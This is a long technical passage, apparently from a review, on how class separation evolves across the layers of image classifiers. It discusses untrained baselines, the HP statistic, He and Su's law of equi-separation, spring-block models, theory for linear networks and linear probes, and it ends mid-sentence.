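The mathematics of random projections predicts that a dense layer with random weights will roughly preserve the relative distances between images if it has enough outputs. Each output is a random weighted sum of the inputs, so the squared difference between two images in one output is a very noisy estimate of their squared distance at the input, up to a constant factor. The squared distance after the layer is the sum of these estimates, and their errors partly cancel. If the weights are independent and normally distributed, the relative standard deviation of the sum is √(2/*k*) for *k* outputs, which is 6 per cent with 512 outputs and 45 per cent with ten.

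HP depends only on the order of the distances, so multiplying them all by the same number leaves the tree unchanged. Suppose one neighbour's squared distance from an image is 20 per cent larger than another's, and the two neighbours lie in unrelated directions. A random layer with 512 outputs reverses their order about 2 per cent of the time. A random layer with ten outputs reverses it about 39 per cent of the time, because ten random sums are too few to preserve which images are close.

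A random ReLU layer should change HP little, because it should largely keep the order of the distances between points. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, proved that a wide layer of this kind approximately preserves the structure of data that have few underlying dimensions. They also state that ReLU shrinks distances most between points at a small angle to each other, which would pull similar images together even without training. But the expected distances shrink more at larger angles. For two points at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to each other, the layer reduces the distance from 1.41 to about 0.83, a fall of 42 per cent. If the angle is 20 degrees, the distance falls from 0.35 to 0.24, or by 32 per cent. The closer pair is still closer after the layer.

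Giryes and colleagues' claim that the input is recoverable does not apply to a classifier's last layer, which outputs only class labels. Their proofs cover dense layers and leave convolution and pooling for later work. According to *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026), other researchers have since extended the analysis of angles to random convolutional networks.

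On CIFAR-10, pooling increased separation even in the untrained network, raising HP by about 0.04 to 0.05. A gain of this size at a pooling layer is therefore not evidence of learning. Pooling probably has this effect because it makes the exact position of a pattern less important, so similar images that differ by a small shift move closer together.

An untrained baseline can also change the interpretation of a trained network's results. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a small network that distinguishes cats from cars. It reduces the network's features to a two-dimensional map and checks whether each test image's nearest neighbour has the same label. The labels match for 78 per cent of images with trained features and about 62 per cent with untrained ones. The book describes the untrained map as having no visible structure, but 62 per cent is above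 the 50 per cent expected from guessing if the classes are equally common. The untrained network therefore already achieves about 12 of the 28 percentage points by which the trained network beats guessing. Running the same check on the raw images would show whether those 12 points come from the pixels themselves.

The same problem occurs in language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in three models and in copies with random weights. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the trained models score between 0.76 and 0.84 and the random copies between 0.60 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between the input vectors that survive random projection. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a popular automated score of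 feature interpretability was similar for trained and randomised models.

### Shuffled labels on training and validation images

On the training images with shuffled labels, the activation function after the first dense layer of the trained network raises HP by about 0.2, and the last dense layer raises it by about 0.75. These two steps account for nearly all the possible separation, because random labels have an expected HP of zero at the input and the maximum HP is just below 1. Both increases are far too large to be chance, since HP for one pair of randomly labelled classes has a standard deviation of at most about 0.022 with 1,000 points per class.

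On the validation images, neither step gives a consistent gain. If the validation labels are random too, this result is guaranteed, because no representation of an image can predict a label that has nothing to do with it. The validation curve is then useful more as a test of the procedure than of the network. By the formula of Berisha and colleagues, an HP of 0.95 on the training images would suggest that a classifier could tell two classes apart with an error of 1.3 to 2.5 per cent, while the lowest possible error for new images with random labels is 50 per cent. The formula assumes that the points are a fresh sample from the two classes, which the training images are not if the network has already been fitted to them.

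*Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that several networks trained to fit the same random labels perfectly still made substantially different predictions for unseen images.

The location of the jump, however, doesn't show where the network memorises. Linear probes could test whether the last dense layer does the memorising. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) places memorisation in the convolutional layers of an 11-layer network.

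With shuffled labels, a flat curve in the early layers can also hide what those layers have learned. Each shuffled "class" is a random mixture of cats, lorries, frogs and the other categories, so an early layer could group the frogs together perfectly and HP computed with the shuffled labels would still be near zero. Detecting that grouping requires scoring the layer with the true labels as well.

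Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied eight combinations of network and dataset, shuffling between none and all of the training labels. At each layer, they found the directions that account for 99 per cent of the variation in the representations of each class's training images. They then assigned each test image to the class whose directions made the smallest angle with the image's representation. This procedure doesn't alter the network and needs no iterative training.

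When they used the true training labels to find the directions, the procedure classified test images far better than the network did. The largest improvement for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 229 per cent, which means more than three times the network's own accuracy. For AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-100, it was 338 per cent. Even with the corrupted labels that the network had trained on, at least one layer beat the network's own accuracy significantly in all but one case. (The corrupted labels still carry some information unless all of them are random, and even then one in ten is correct by chance when there are ten classes.)

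A network that gives useless answers can still have layers in which the true classes are easy to tell apart. Ketha and Ramaswamy conclude that the network retains the ability to generalise but reads out its own representations badly. The untrained network is an important baseline for this claim because random layers preserve much of the class separation in the pixels. Some of the separation their procedure finds may therefore have survived training rather than been produced by it.

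Training on partly or wholly random labels can still teach early layers something about the true classes. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) scored mislabelled images with both their true and their false labels, and found that only the later layers grouped them by the false ones. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) made a similar comparison, using nearest-neighbour classifiers in networks trained on random labels and altered versions of each image. The random labels became predictable only in the projector, the layers placed after the main network.

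### True labels on photographs and digits

With the true CIFAR-10 labels, the last pooling layer and the last dense layer increase HP on both training and validation images, whereas the gains with shuffled labels are limited to training images.

Pooling has no weights to train, so part of the gain measured at the pooling layer is due to training in earlier layers. Pooling raised HP by 0.04 to 0.05 even in the untrained network. Any larger gain in the trained network comes from the convolutions before it, which have learned to produce maps that pooling can use. Likewise, the activation function that added 0.2 with shuffled labels did so because the dense layer before it had learned to produce suitable values.

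At the last dense layer, comparing HP before and after the layer understates the effect of training, because a random layer of that size reduces separation while the trained one increases it. If the random layer lowered HP by 0.1 and the trained one raised it by 0.3, training would account for a difference of 0.4. That difference can't all be credited to the layer's ten outputs and their weights, because the trained layer also receives better input. Replacing only the last layer of a trained network with a random one would show how much the trained layer's own weights contribute.

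The validation images are necessary even when every label is correct, because networks also memorise during ordinary training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) assigned a random label to each training image but trained the network only on the correct labels. A single fully connected layer could still predict about 70 per cent of the random labels from the network's features. The same kind of layer failed with the untrained network's features, so the network must have learned to tell individual training images apart. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, almost none of the random labels could be predicted from the first layer's features, but most could be predicted from those of later layers.

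Training images can therefore look better separated in late layers than new images of the same classes, as they did in Ho's LeNet-5. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that by the end of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training images of each class had formed a tight cluster, while the test images had not.

### How much the significance tests can show

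The large effects in the experiment hardly need a test, but the small ones do, and most of the tests suit the data poorly. They are unpaired, so they don't match each pair of classes' entry value with its exit value. Cats and dogs may be hard to separate at both entry and exit, while frogs and ships may be easy to separate at both. These differences between pairs can hide a small improvement in every pair.

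Suppose the 45 values have a standard deviation of 0.17 and a layer raises every one of them by exactly 0.05. The standard error of the difference between the averages is then about 0.036, so an unpaired test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.08 and does not detect the change. A paired test can use the probability that all 45 changes would be positive if each were equally likely to be positive or negative, which is less than one in a trillion.

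A non-significant result in an unpaired test is therefore weak evidence that a layer does nothing. In Waagen and colleagues' supplement, for example, HP rises significantly from the input to the second pooling layer, although no single layer in that range produces a significant rise.

The tests can also err in the other direction, because the 45 pairs are not independent. Each class belongs to nine of them, so if a layer becomes good at recognising frogs, nine values rise together, but the test treats them as nine separate pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, where each class adds its own fixed amount to the change in all its pairs and nothing else varies, the standard error of the average change is three times what it would be for 45 independent values. A result that seems to be three standard errors from zero is then only one standard error from zero.

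The five trained copies give 225 values per layer, but these come from the same ten classes and the same images. A more cautious approach would average the 45 changes within each copy and treat the five averages as the data. But five averages have only 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs, so even if all five are positive, the one-sided p-value of the paired test is 1/32, or 0.031, which is not significant at 0.025. Six copies would be enough, because the smallest possible p-value would be 1/64, or 0.016.

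Waagen and colleagues also ran many tests without correcting for their number. If a network had no effect on separation, 40 independent tests at 0.025 would still produce one significant result on average, with a 64 per cent chance of at least one. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests would guard against this but would also miss more real effects. The jump of 0.75 would easily remain significant after this correction. Marginal changes at other layers might not, and they are more credible if they appear on both training and validation images. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) uses exact tests, but for a different measure of class separation.

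A more serious concern is that the CIFAR-10 result depends on the choice of distance. The supplement repeats the analysis with cosine distance, which compares the angles between vectors and ignores their lengths. The gains on validation images at the last pooling layer and the last dense layer are then no longer significant. One possible reason is that the lengths carry part of the class difference, but the effect was not very large to begin with, so a modest change could also have made it non-significant. Comparing the sizes of the gains under the two distances would be more informative than comparing their statistical significance.

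On MNIST, the main limitation is the HP scale. Pairs of digits already have HP values between 0.9 and 1.0 in the raw pixels, so no layer can add more than about 0.1. Even so, a small rise may be a large improvement. With 1,000 images per digit, a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 means that the number of links between two digits falls from 100 to ten and, by the formula of Berisha and colleagues, the upper limit on the lowest possible error falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent. On an ordinary plot, this tenfold reduction looks smaller than a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 on photographs, where the number of links only falls from 800 to 600. Plotting 1 − HP on a logarithmic scale would make the improvement visible, although with only ten links left, a few unusual images could noticeably change the result.

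## Whether every layer separates the classes by the same factor

In *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, He and Su (2023) concluded that every layer improves class separation by the same factor, which they call the law of equi-separation. They plotted separability layer by layer for trained image classifiers on a logarithmic axis, where a constant factor per layer produces a straight line, and got nearly straight lines.

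### Separation fuzziness

He and Su's measure compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. Take *n* points in *K* classes, where class *k* has *n<sub>k</sub>* points *x<sub>ki</sub>* with mean $\bar x_k$, and the mean of all the points is $\bar x$. Two matrices describe the spread between and within classes:

$$S_b=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(\bar x_k-\bar x)(\bar x_k-\bar x)^\top \qquad S_w=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}(x_{ki}-\bar x_k)(x_{ki}-\bar x_k)^\top$$

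Separation fuzziness is

$$D=\mathrm{Tr}\left(S_w S_b^{+}\right)$$

where the trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. $S_b^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts $S_b$ in the directions in which the class means differ and ignores all other directions. An ordinary inverse usually doesn't exist, because the means of ten classes differ in at most nine directions and most layers have far more units than that. Lower fuzziness means better separation.

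For two equally large classes, the formula reduces to *D* = *s*²/*m*², where *m* is half the distance between the class means and *s* is the standard deviation within the classes along the line through the means. This equals 2/F1 if F1, the Fisher ratio, is computed along that line instead of for a single unit.

Like F1, fuzziness therefore fails to detect the separation between classes with the same mean, such as a disc and the ring around it. But it is largely unaffected by units unrelated to the class, which can push the GDV close to zero.

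### Nearly straight lines in nine networks

He and Su trained fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST. They trained each depth with three optimisers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with momentum, and Adam. Each hidden layer had 100 units, with batch normalisation before every ReLU. The networks trained for 600 epochs on 1,000 images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels.

They then computed the fuzziness of the training images at the input and after every layer except the final classifier. If *D*<sub>0</sub> is the fuzziness of the raw pixels and *D<sub>l</sub>* the fuzziness after layer *l*, the law states that

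$$D_l\approx\rho^{\,l}D_0$$

with the same ratio ρ, between 0 and 1, for every layer. The correlation between log *D<sub>l</sub>* and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000 in all nine networks. In the 20-layer network trained with Adam, ρ was 0.818, which halves the fuzziness every 3.45 layers.

The ratio depends on the dataset, the depth and the length of training, among other things. The 20-layer networks even ended with higher fuzziness than the 8-layer ones, and He and Su use such comparisons to recommend a depth for each dataset.

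Correlations can be this close to −1 even when the layers reduce fuzziness by different factors. If the steps on the logarithmic axis grew steadily through a 20-layer network until the last was 75 per cent larger than the first, the correlation would still be −0.997. With the same total fall as in the Adam network, the first layer would remove 14 per cent of the fuzziness that reaches it and the last would remove 23 per cent. Publishing the 19 individual ratios would allow a stricter test than the correlation. The 4-layer networks are also a weak test because each provides only four points.

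### Which layer does most

In the 20-layer network with a ratio of 0.818, the first layer removes 18 per cent of the starting fuzziness. After 18 layers, 2.7 per cent is left, so the nineteenth layer removes about 0.5 per cent of the starting value. The first layer's drop is 37 times as large as the nineteenth's on a linear axis, but the two drops are the same size on a logarithmic axis.

Plotting 1/*D* instead, so that higher values mean better separation, reverses the order of the layers' contributions. The first layer then accounts for 0.5 per cent of the total rise and the nineteenth for 19 per cent.

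The answer can change again if separation is measured by classification error. Suppose there are two equally large classes and four layers, each of which cuts the fuzziness *D* to a quarter of its previous value. Suppose also that in every representation both classes are normally distributed along the line through their means, and that a classifier splits this line halfway between the means. Its error is Φ(−1/√*D*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

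| Layer | Fuzziness *D* after the layer | Fall in *D* | Rise in 1/*D* | Error after the layer | Fall in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 16 | – | – | 40.1% | – |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 0.19 | 30.9% | 9.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 15.9% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.3% | 13.6 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 12 | 0.003% | 2.3 |

Layer 1 separates the classes most when measured by fuzziness, layer 4 by its inverse and layer 2 by error, while all four contribute equally on the logarithmic axis. The points are the same in every column, so which layer separates the classes most depends on the measure and the axis. Ho found that nearest-neighbour error fell most in the last layers of LeNet-5. Even if the networks had been the same, this would be consistent with fuzziness falling by the same factor at every layer.

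### Late training, training images and batch normalisation

The law describes networks late in training. Before training, fuzziness may rise from layer to layer. During training, the layers near the input improve first, and the later ones catch up. In a 20-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, the straight line appeared around epoch 100, with a correlation of −0.996, and became steeper as training continued.

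The straight line appears earlier in training than neural collapse. In neural collapse, the last-layer representations of each class shrink towards a single point after the training error has vanished (summarised by Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*). The class means become equally far apart, the classifier's weights line up with them, and the network in effect assigns each input to the nearest mean. He and Su found that fuzziness in the last layer did not settle until after epoch 400, about 300 epochs after the straight line had appeared.

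The law describes the images that the network was trained on, and He and Su found only a "fuzzy version" of it on test images. They report the pattern for training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 images, although fuzziness may fall more slowly per layer with more images. Fuzziness also fell much more slowly when five classes had 500 images each and the other five had 100 each.

Batch normalisation also seems necessary. Without it, the networks were hard to train, and the line was often unclear even in those that trained well. He and Su suggest that batch normalisation makes the layers more alike.

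### Convolutions and blocks

The pattern is less exact in convolutional networks. He and Su found it in versions of AlexNet and VGG after changing the filter sizes and the number of channels. They also tested a stripped-down VGG with no pooling and only one fully connected layer. The line was straight with 64 channels on Fashion-MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10, but not with every number of channels they tried. Because the law holds only after such adjustments, it is closer to a description of certain networks than to a general rule. He and Su write that the law needs a "delicate balance" of depth, filter size, pooling and image size in convolutional networks, and that a different measure may suit them better.

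In residual networks, the law failed from layer to layer but held when He and Su measured only at the end of each block, a residual unit of two or three layers. Measuring there captures the block's full output rather than only the correction computed by its branch. They found the same pattern by block in DenseNet161, a densely connected network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

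However, measuring by block leaves fewer points to test. One of the residual networks had only four blocks, two with three layers and two with two layers. He and Su also note that blocks with more layers seem to reduce fuzziness more, so we can expect equal factors per block only when the blocks are alike. The line was less clear in the deeper ResNet18, and they found no such line in the language model BERT.

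### How training settings bend the line

He and Su trained each network with several learning rates, which set the size of the weight adjustments, using seven for SGD and five for Adam. They kept the network whose final curve fitted the law best, so the correlations near −1 describe the best cases rather than typical ones. In a separate comparison of 9-layer networks, they report that the law held at learning rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, so it does not depend on one exact value.

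Outside that range, the learning rate can change the curve's shape considerably. In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) trained networks with seven hidden layers on 2,560 MNIST images and averaged ten runs for each setting. They varied four sources of randomness in training: the learning rate, the batch size, dropout, and errors added to the images and labels. They also varied the activation function in steps from a straight line, which leaves the values unchanged, to a ReLU.

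The later layers separated the classes by larger factors than the early ones when the activation function was strongly nonlinear and there was little noise. The pattern reversed with a nearly linear function and a lot of noise. The curve was straight, with every layer separating the classes by the same factor, only between these extremes. All four kinds of noise had this effect, and curves from training and test images had similar shapes.

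Shi and colleagues explain this with a mechanical model, a row of blocks connected by springs. One end of the row is fixed and corresponds to the input. The other end corresponds to the output, and the force pulling on it represents the effect of the labels. The stretch of each spring represents how much the logarithm of the measure falls at one layer.

Without friction, all the springs stretch equally. With friction, the force on each block counteracts part of the pull, so the springs nearer the fixed end stretch less. If μ is the friction on each block and *k* is the stiffness of each spring, each spring stretches μ/*k* more than its neighbour on the fixed side. For example, if eight springs stretch by one centimetre on average and μ/*k* is 0.1 centimetres, the stretches increase from 0.65 centimetres at the fixed end to 1.35 centimetres at the pulled end.

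Shaking the chain corresponds to noise in training. It sometimes pushes blocks backwards, where they meet a different friction. With strong shaking, the difference between neighbouring springs becomes

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{forward}}-\mu_{\text{backward}}}{2k}$$

If backward friction in the example is three times forward friction, the difference is −0.1 centimetres and the order reverses, so the springs near the fixed end stretch most. Shi and colleagues argue that backward friction is larger because noise builds up from layer to layer, so the training signal is noisiest in the last layers.

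The model reproduces the shapes of the curves, but it is an analogy rather than a derivation. Shi and colleagues chose the friction and noise values to make the chain resemble the networks. A stronger test would fit these values on some networks and use them to predict the curves of others.

Shi and colleagues also found curves that the simple chain doesn't explain. In a 20-layer network, separation stopped improving and partly got worse between the fourteenth and eighteenth layers. With larger training sets, the curves were more likely to be wavy. Replacing batch normalisation with a fixed scaling kept the general pattern but made the curves less smooth and more variable between runs. This suggests that batch normalisation helps produce He and Su's neat lines but does not by itself determine how much each layer improves separation.

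### Whether equal factors go with better predictions

He and Su tested whether networks that follow the law also do better on new images. They trained two 20-layer networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, reduced to one colour channel and 10 by 10 pixels. They trained one network in the ordinary way. In the other, they trained the first ten layers with the last ten frozen, then the last ten with the first ten frozen.

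| | Ordinary training | Frozen training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a straight line | −0.997 | −0.971 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Training loss | 0.0021 | 0.0019 |
| Test accuracy | 23.85% | 19.67% |

The network with the straighter line did better on new images, although both fitted the training images perfectly. If He and Su used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points, so the choice of test images can't explain the gap. But freezing also prevented the two halves from adapting to each other, which could have lowered accuracy and bent the line without one causing the other. One pair of networks isn't enough to tell whether that happened or whether the uneven separation itself lowered accuracy.

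The ordinary network also shows how little a straight line on training images reveals about new ones. Its correlation was −0.997, yet it misclassified three quarters of the test images. (Guessing would misclassify nine tenths.)

Shi and colleagues provide broader evidence, with test accuracy highest where the curve was straightest in most of their comparisons. For one network on MNIST, accuracy was 91.93 per cent at the lowest of three learning rates, where the later layers did more of the separation, 92.52 per cent at the middle rate, where the curve was straightest, and 89.99 per cent at the highest, where the early layers did more. With 10,000 test images and one run per setting, the difference between the lowest and middle rates could easily be chance, but the difference between the middle and highest rates is too large to come from the choice of images.

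They also changed the dropout in a convolutional network partway through training. Most of the class separation was happening in the later layers until 5 per cent dropout straightened the curve and raised test accuracy. Increasing dropout to 30 per cent bent the curve the other way and lowered accuracy. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated networks, but dropout can reduce overfitting regardless of the curve's shape, so moderate noise may produce both straight curves and good accuracy. To test whether the shape itself matters, one could penalise bends in the curve during training while keeping the noise the same.

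The law also has exceptions. When Shi and colleagues varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, the most accurate networks had slightly bent curves, with later layers separating the classes more than earlier ones. He and Su acknowledge that some networks with good test performance don't follow the law, though they could adjust such networks to follow it with about the same or better accuracy.

He and Su also give a mathematical reason to prefer equal factors. The fraction of fuzziness left after all the layers is the product of their ratios. If disturbing the weights adds the same small amount to every ratio, the product changes least when the ratios are equal. For example, two layers with ratios of 0.2 and 0.2 leave 4 per cent of the fuzziness, as do two layers with ratios of 0.4 and 0.1. Adding 0.01 to each ratio leaves 4.41 per cent in the equal case and 4.51 per cent in the unequal one.

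The argument depends on the kind of disturbance. If the disturbance raises every ratio by 5 per cent of its own value, the total rises by 10.25 per cent in both cases, so equal factors have no advantage. He and Su themselves call it improbable that a disturbance would change every ratio by the same amount.

### Why linear networks can have equal factors

Most mathematical explanations of the law concern deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. He and Su considered activation functions crucial, because linear operations leave fuzziness roughly unchanged. Shi and colleagues likewise found that fuzziness could not show the differences between layers in their linear networks.

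This is not true of every linear operation. Suppose two classes have means at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each class has a variance of 0.01 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. Their fuzziness is 0.25. Dividing the second coordinate by ten, which is a linear operation, lowers it to 0.01.

The theoretical work uses a simpler measure, the trace ratio:

$$C=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S_w)}{\mathrm{Tr}(S_b)}$$

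Shi and colleagues also used the logarithm of this ratio for their main curves. The ratio counts the spread within classes in every direction, including directions in which the class means don't differ. If one unit separates two classes perfectly and 99 others contain only noise of the same variance, the trace ratio is 99, while the fuzziness is zero apart from sampling error. A proof about the trace ratio therefore doesn't automatically prove He and Su's law.

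In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) start each layer as a rotation or reflection multiplied by a small number ε. Under their assumptions, training changes the layer in at most 2*K* directions for *K* classes, and the layer still multiplies its input by ε in all other directions. Most differences between images of the same class lie in these unchanged directions, so every layer multiplies their variance by the same factor, ε². Differences between classes don't shrink in this way, because the network uses them to produce the labels.

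Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, estimate that each layer multiplies the trace ratio by about ε²/*n*<sup>1/*L*</sup>, where *n* is the number of images per class and *L* is the number of layers. For ε = 0.3, ten images per class and six layers, the factor is about 0.06, so each layer reduces the trace ratio by about 94 per cent. In this setting the factors are equal largely because all the layers started at the same scale.

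Yaras and colleagues proved only an upper limit for each layer's factor, 2(√*K* + 1)ε². They tested linear and ReLU networks with five classes and ε = 0.5, for which the limit is 1.6. A limit above one allows separation to get worse, and the theorem's conditions exclude an ε that large. The measured lines were still straight, so the pattern extends beyond what the theorem covers. Wang and colleagues later proved both upper and lower limits.

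Wang and colleagues' assumptions are still far from the conditions in He and Su's experiments. Wang and colleagues assume that the images are nearly at right angles to one another and have at least as many dimensions as there are images. He and Su's main networks received 1,000 images with 100 pixels each, so at most 100 of the images can be at right angles to one another.

Wang and colleagues also measured the separation in angle between class means, as one minus the largest cosine between any two means. They proved a lower bound on this measure that rises by the same amount, not the same factor, at each layer. Even in their idealised network, separation seems to grow by a different rule depending on whether it is measured by the trace ratio or by the angle between classes.

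Gawade and colleagues derive an equal factor for every layer without assuming a particular form for the trained weights. They consider linear networks in which swapping two classes, or two images within a class, leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged. Each layer of width *N* then multiplies the trace ratio by about 1 − *r*/*N*, where *r* depends on the data and the network. Over *L* layers the total factor is about e<sup>−*rL*/*N*</sup>. In wide networks, doubling both the depth and the width barely changes this total, because *r* depends on depth and width only through their ratio.

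Gawade and colleagues compared this prediction with trained linear networks that had 16 layers of 256 units. The data were random samples from four classes with bell-shaped distributions, so the images were not exactly interchangeable. The trace ratio fell more slowly than predicted in the first layers, then fell by the predicted factor in later ones. They state that the law does not hold for general sampled data.

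## Linear separability from layer to layer

In a deep linear network, the trace ratio can fall at every layer even though no layer makes the classes easier for a linear classifier to separate. Linear probes, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measure how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at each layer.

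A probe takes the representation *h* of an image at one layer and turns it into one probability per class:

$$f(h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights, *W* and *b*, to predict the labels, while the network's weights stay fixed. The training problem is convex, so the probe can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. The layer curve is the probe's error on held-out images at each depth.

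### A steady rise in image networks

Alain and Bengio placed a probe after each of the 16 residual units in a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Each probe took its input after the skip connection was added, so it received the full representation. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over all positions in the image.

| Place | Channels | Probe error on validation images, in per cent |
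|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99 |
| Units 1–3 | 256 | 94, 89, 88 |
| Units 4–7 | 512 | 87, 82, 79, 76 |
| Units 8–13 | 1,024 | 77, 69, 67, 62, 57, 51 |
| Units 14–16 | 2,048 | 41, 39, 31 |

The error falls at every unit except the eighth, where it rises by one point. The number of channels grows with depth, and a probe with more inputs can fit more complicated rules, but that can't explain the fall from 77 to 51 per cent between units 8 and 13, which all have 1,024 channels. The figure for the input is less informative. If Alain and Bengio averaged the input in the same way, the probe received only the mean red, green and blue of each photograph.

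For Inception v3, another ImageNet network, Alain and Bengio gave each of 17 probes 1,000 randomly chosen values from its layer. The error again fell gradually with depth. Using the same number of values makes the probes equal in size, but 1,000 values are a quarter of a layer with 4,000 and 0.2 per cent of one with 426,320. Alain and Bengio acknowledge that they found no simple fair solution, though 13 of the 17 layers had more than 100,000 values, so the sample was under 1 per cent of each of those.

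Part of the rise in linear separability can come from the architecture. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, probe error on test images fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the layers before any training, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. In the trained network, the error fell at every step except the output of the first fully connected layer, before its activation function, where it rose slightly.

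Alain and Bengio find this regularity surprising, because training only requires the classes to be linearly separable at the last layer. It does not always hold in networks trained on other tasks. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) describes an image model trained on a predictive task. Its probe accuracy rises up to a middle block and then falls at the output. On MNIST, a probe on its best layer reached 87.3 per cent accuracy, below the 91.6 per cent of a linear classifier on raw pixels. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compares probes at an early, a middle and a deep layer of several models. Probes did best at the deep layer in most models, but at the middle layer in iGPT, a generative model trained without labels.

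Probes can also reveal a fault that does not show in the network's own error. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately impractical network for MNIST, with 128 fully connected layers and a skip connection past the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped half.

### Whether a probe distorts the network

Schilling and colleagues object that adding a classifier at a hidden layer affects the original representations in an unknown way, so the classifier's accuracy describes a "distorted system".

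Training a probe on frozen activations can't change the network that produced them. Alain and Bengio saved ResNet-50's activations to disk and trained the probes from those files, which let them process about 60 times as many images per second as they could by running the network. In *Hidden Classification Layers*, the added classifiers can change the network because they take part in its training.

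Schilling and colleagues are right, however, that the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on the first layers alone. It also depends on how many images the probe learns from, how many values it receives, how long it trains and how it is regularised. For example, a penalty on large weights discourages the probe from relying on a unit with small values. Multiplying that unit's output by ten can then lower the probe's error, even though the best possible linear classifier is no better than before.

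Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want a minimal probe, so that any success can be attributed to the representation, while others want the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the layer. The most expressive probe is less useful for comparing layers, because no layer adds information about the label, and an unlimited probe with unlimited data could therefore never do better at a later layer than at an earlier one. The curve improves with depth only because the probe is limited. A linear probe is a natural choice for a classifier, since the network's own last layer also has to predict the label linearly.

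### What a linear layer cannot do

A purely linear layer can't make two classes linearly separable if they were not so before. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose the layer computes *y* = *Wx* + *b*, and a hyperplane separates its outputs, so that *v*·*y* + *c* is positive for class A and negative for class B.
2. Substituting for *y* gives *v*·(*Wx* + *b*) + *c* = (*W*<sup>T</sup>*v*)·*x* + (*v*·*b* + *c*).
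3. The right-hand side is a linear function of *x* with the same signs, so a hyperplane already separated the inputs.

The same substitution turns any linear classifier on the layer's outputs into one on its inputs that makes the same mistakes. A convolution, a fully connected layer, an average-pooling layer or batch normalisation in evaluation mode therefore can't reduce the lowest possible linear error. It can rise, because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs may discard the direction that separated the classes. Only a nonlinear step, such as ReLU, tanh or max pooling, can reduce it.

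This fits the small rise in the MNIST network, which occurred at a linear step. But Alain and Bengio also placed probes before and after each convolution, and the error fell across those linear steps too. The best possible linear classifier can't have improved there, so the probe must have become easier to train, or better at generalising from a limited number of images.

### The network with shuffled labels

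The last dense layer in Waagen and colleagues' network turns 512 values into ten scores, one per class. The difference between any two classes' scores is a linear function of those values. If the network trained on shuffled labels gives every training image its assigned label, this difference is positive for images in one class and negative for images in the other, so every pair of classes is already linearly separable before the last layer. If the network gives only 95 per cent of the training images their assigned labels, some linear classifier on the 512 values also does so for at least 95 per cent.

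Yet the HP statistic jumps by about 0.75 at this layer. The jump reflects a change in distances, and the labels must have become linearly readable earlier. The layer can cause the jump by shrinking distances along the directions in which images with the same label differ, much as rescaling one coordinate changed every nearest neighbour in the four-point example.

The shuffled labels could become linearly separable much earlier simply because the first ReLU layer has so many dimensions. After Waagen and colleagues set aside validation images, CIFAR-10 has about 4,000 training images per class, or 8,000 per pair of shuffled classes. A hyperplane in the 3,072 dimensions of the raw pixels will almost never split 8,000 randomly labelled images correctly. The first ReLU outputs about 30,000 values per image, which is normally enough to fit any labelling of 8,000 images. A probe scored on the training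 images could therefore succeed at that layer even if the layer had memorised nothing.

When a network is trained on random labels, a better control than held-out images, which don't help in this case, would be to fit a second probe to a fresh set of random labels for the same training images. If the labels the network trained on are easier to fit than the fresh ones at some layer, that layer's representation reflects memorisation.

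### Minkowski-difference measures

Training a probe at every layer after every epoch is slow. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, proposed measures that are faster to compute. They start from the Minkowski difference of two classes, the set of all vectors *a* − *b* from a point of class B to a point of class A. A hyperplane can separate the classes exactly when all these vectors lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. Their basic measure is the largest share of vectors that any such hyperplane can have on one side:

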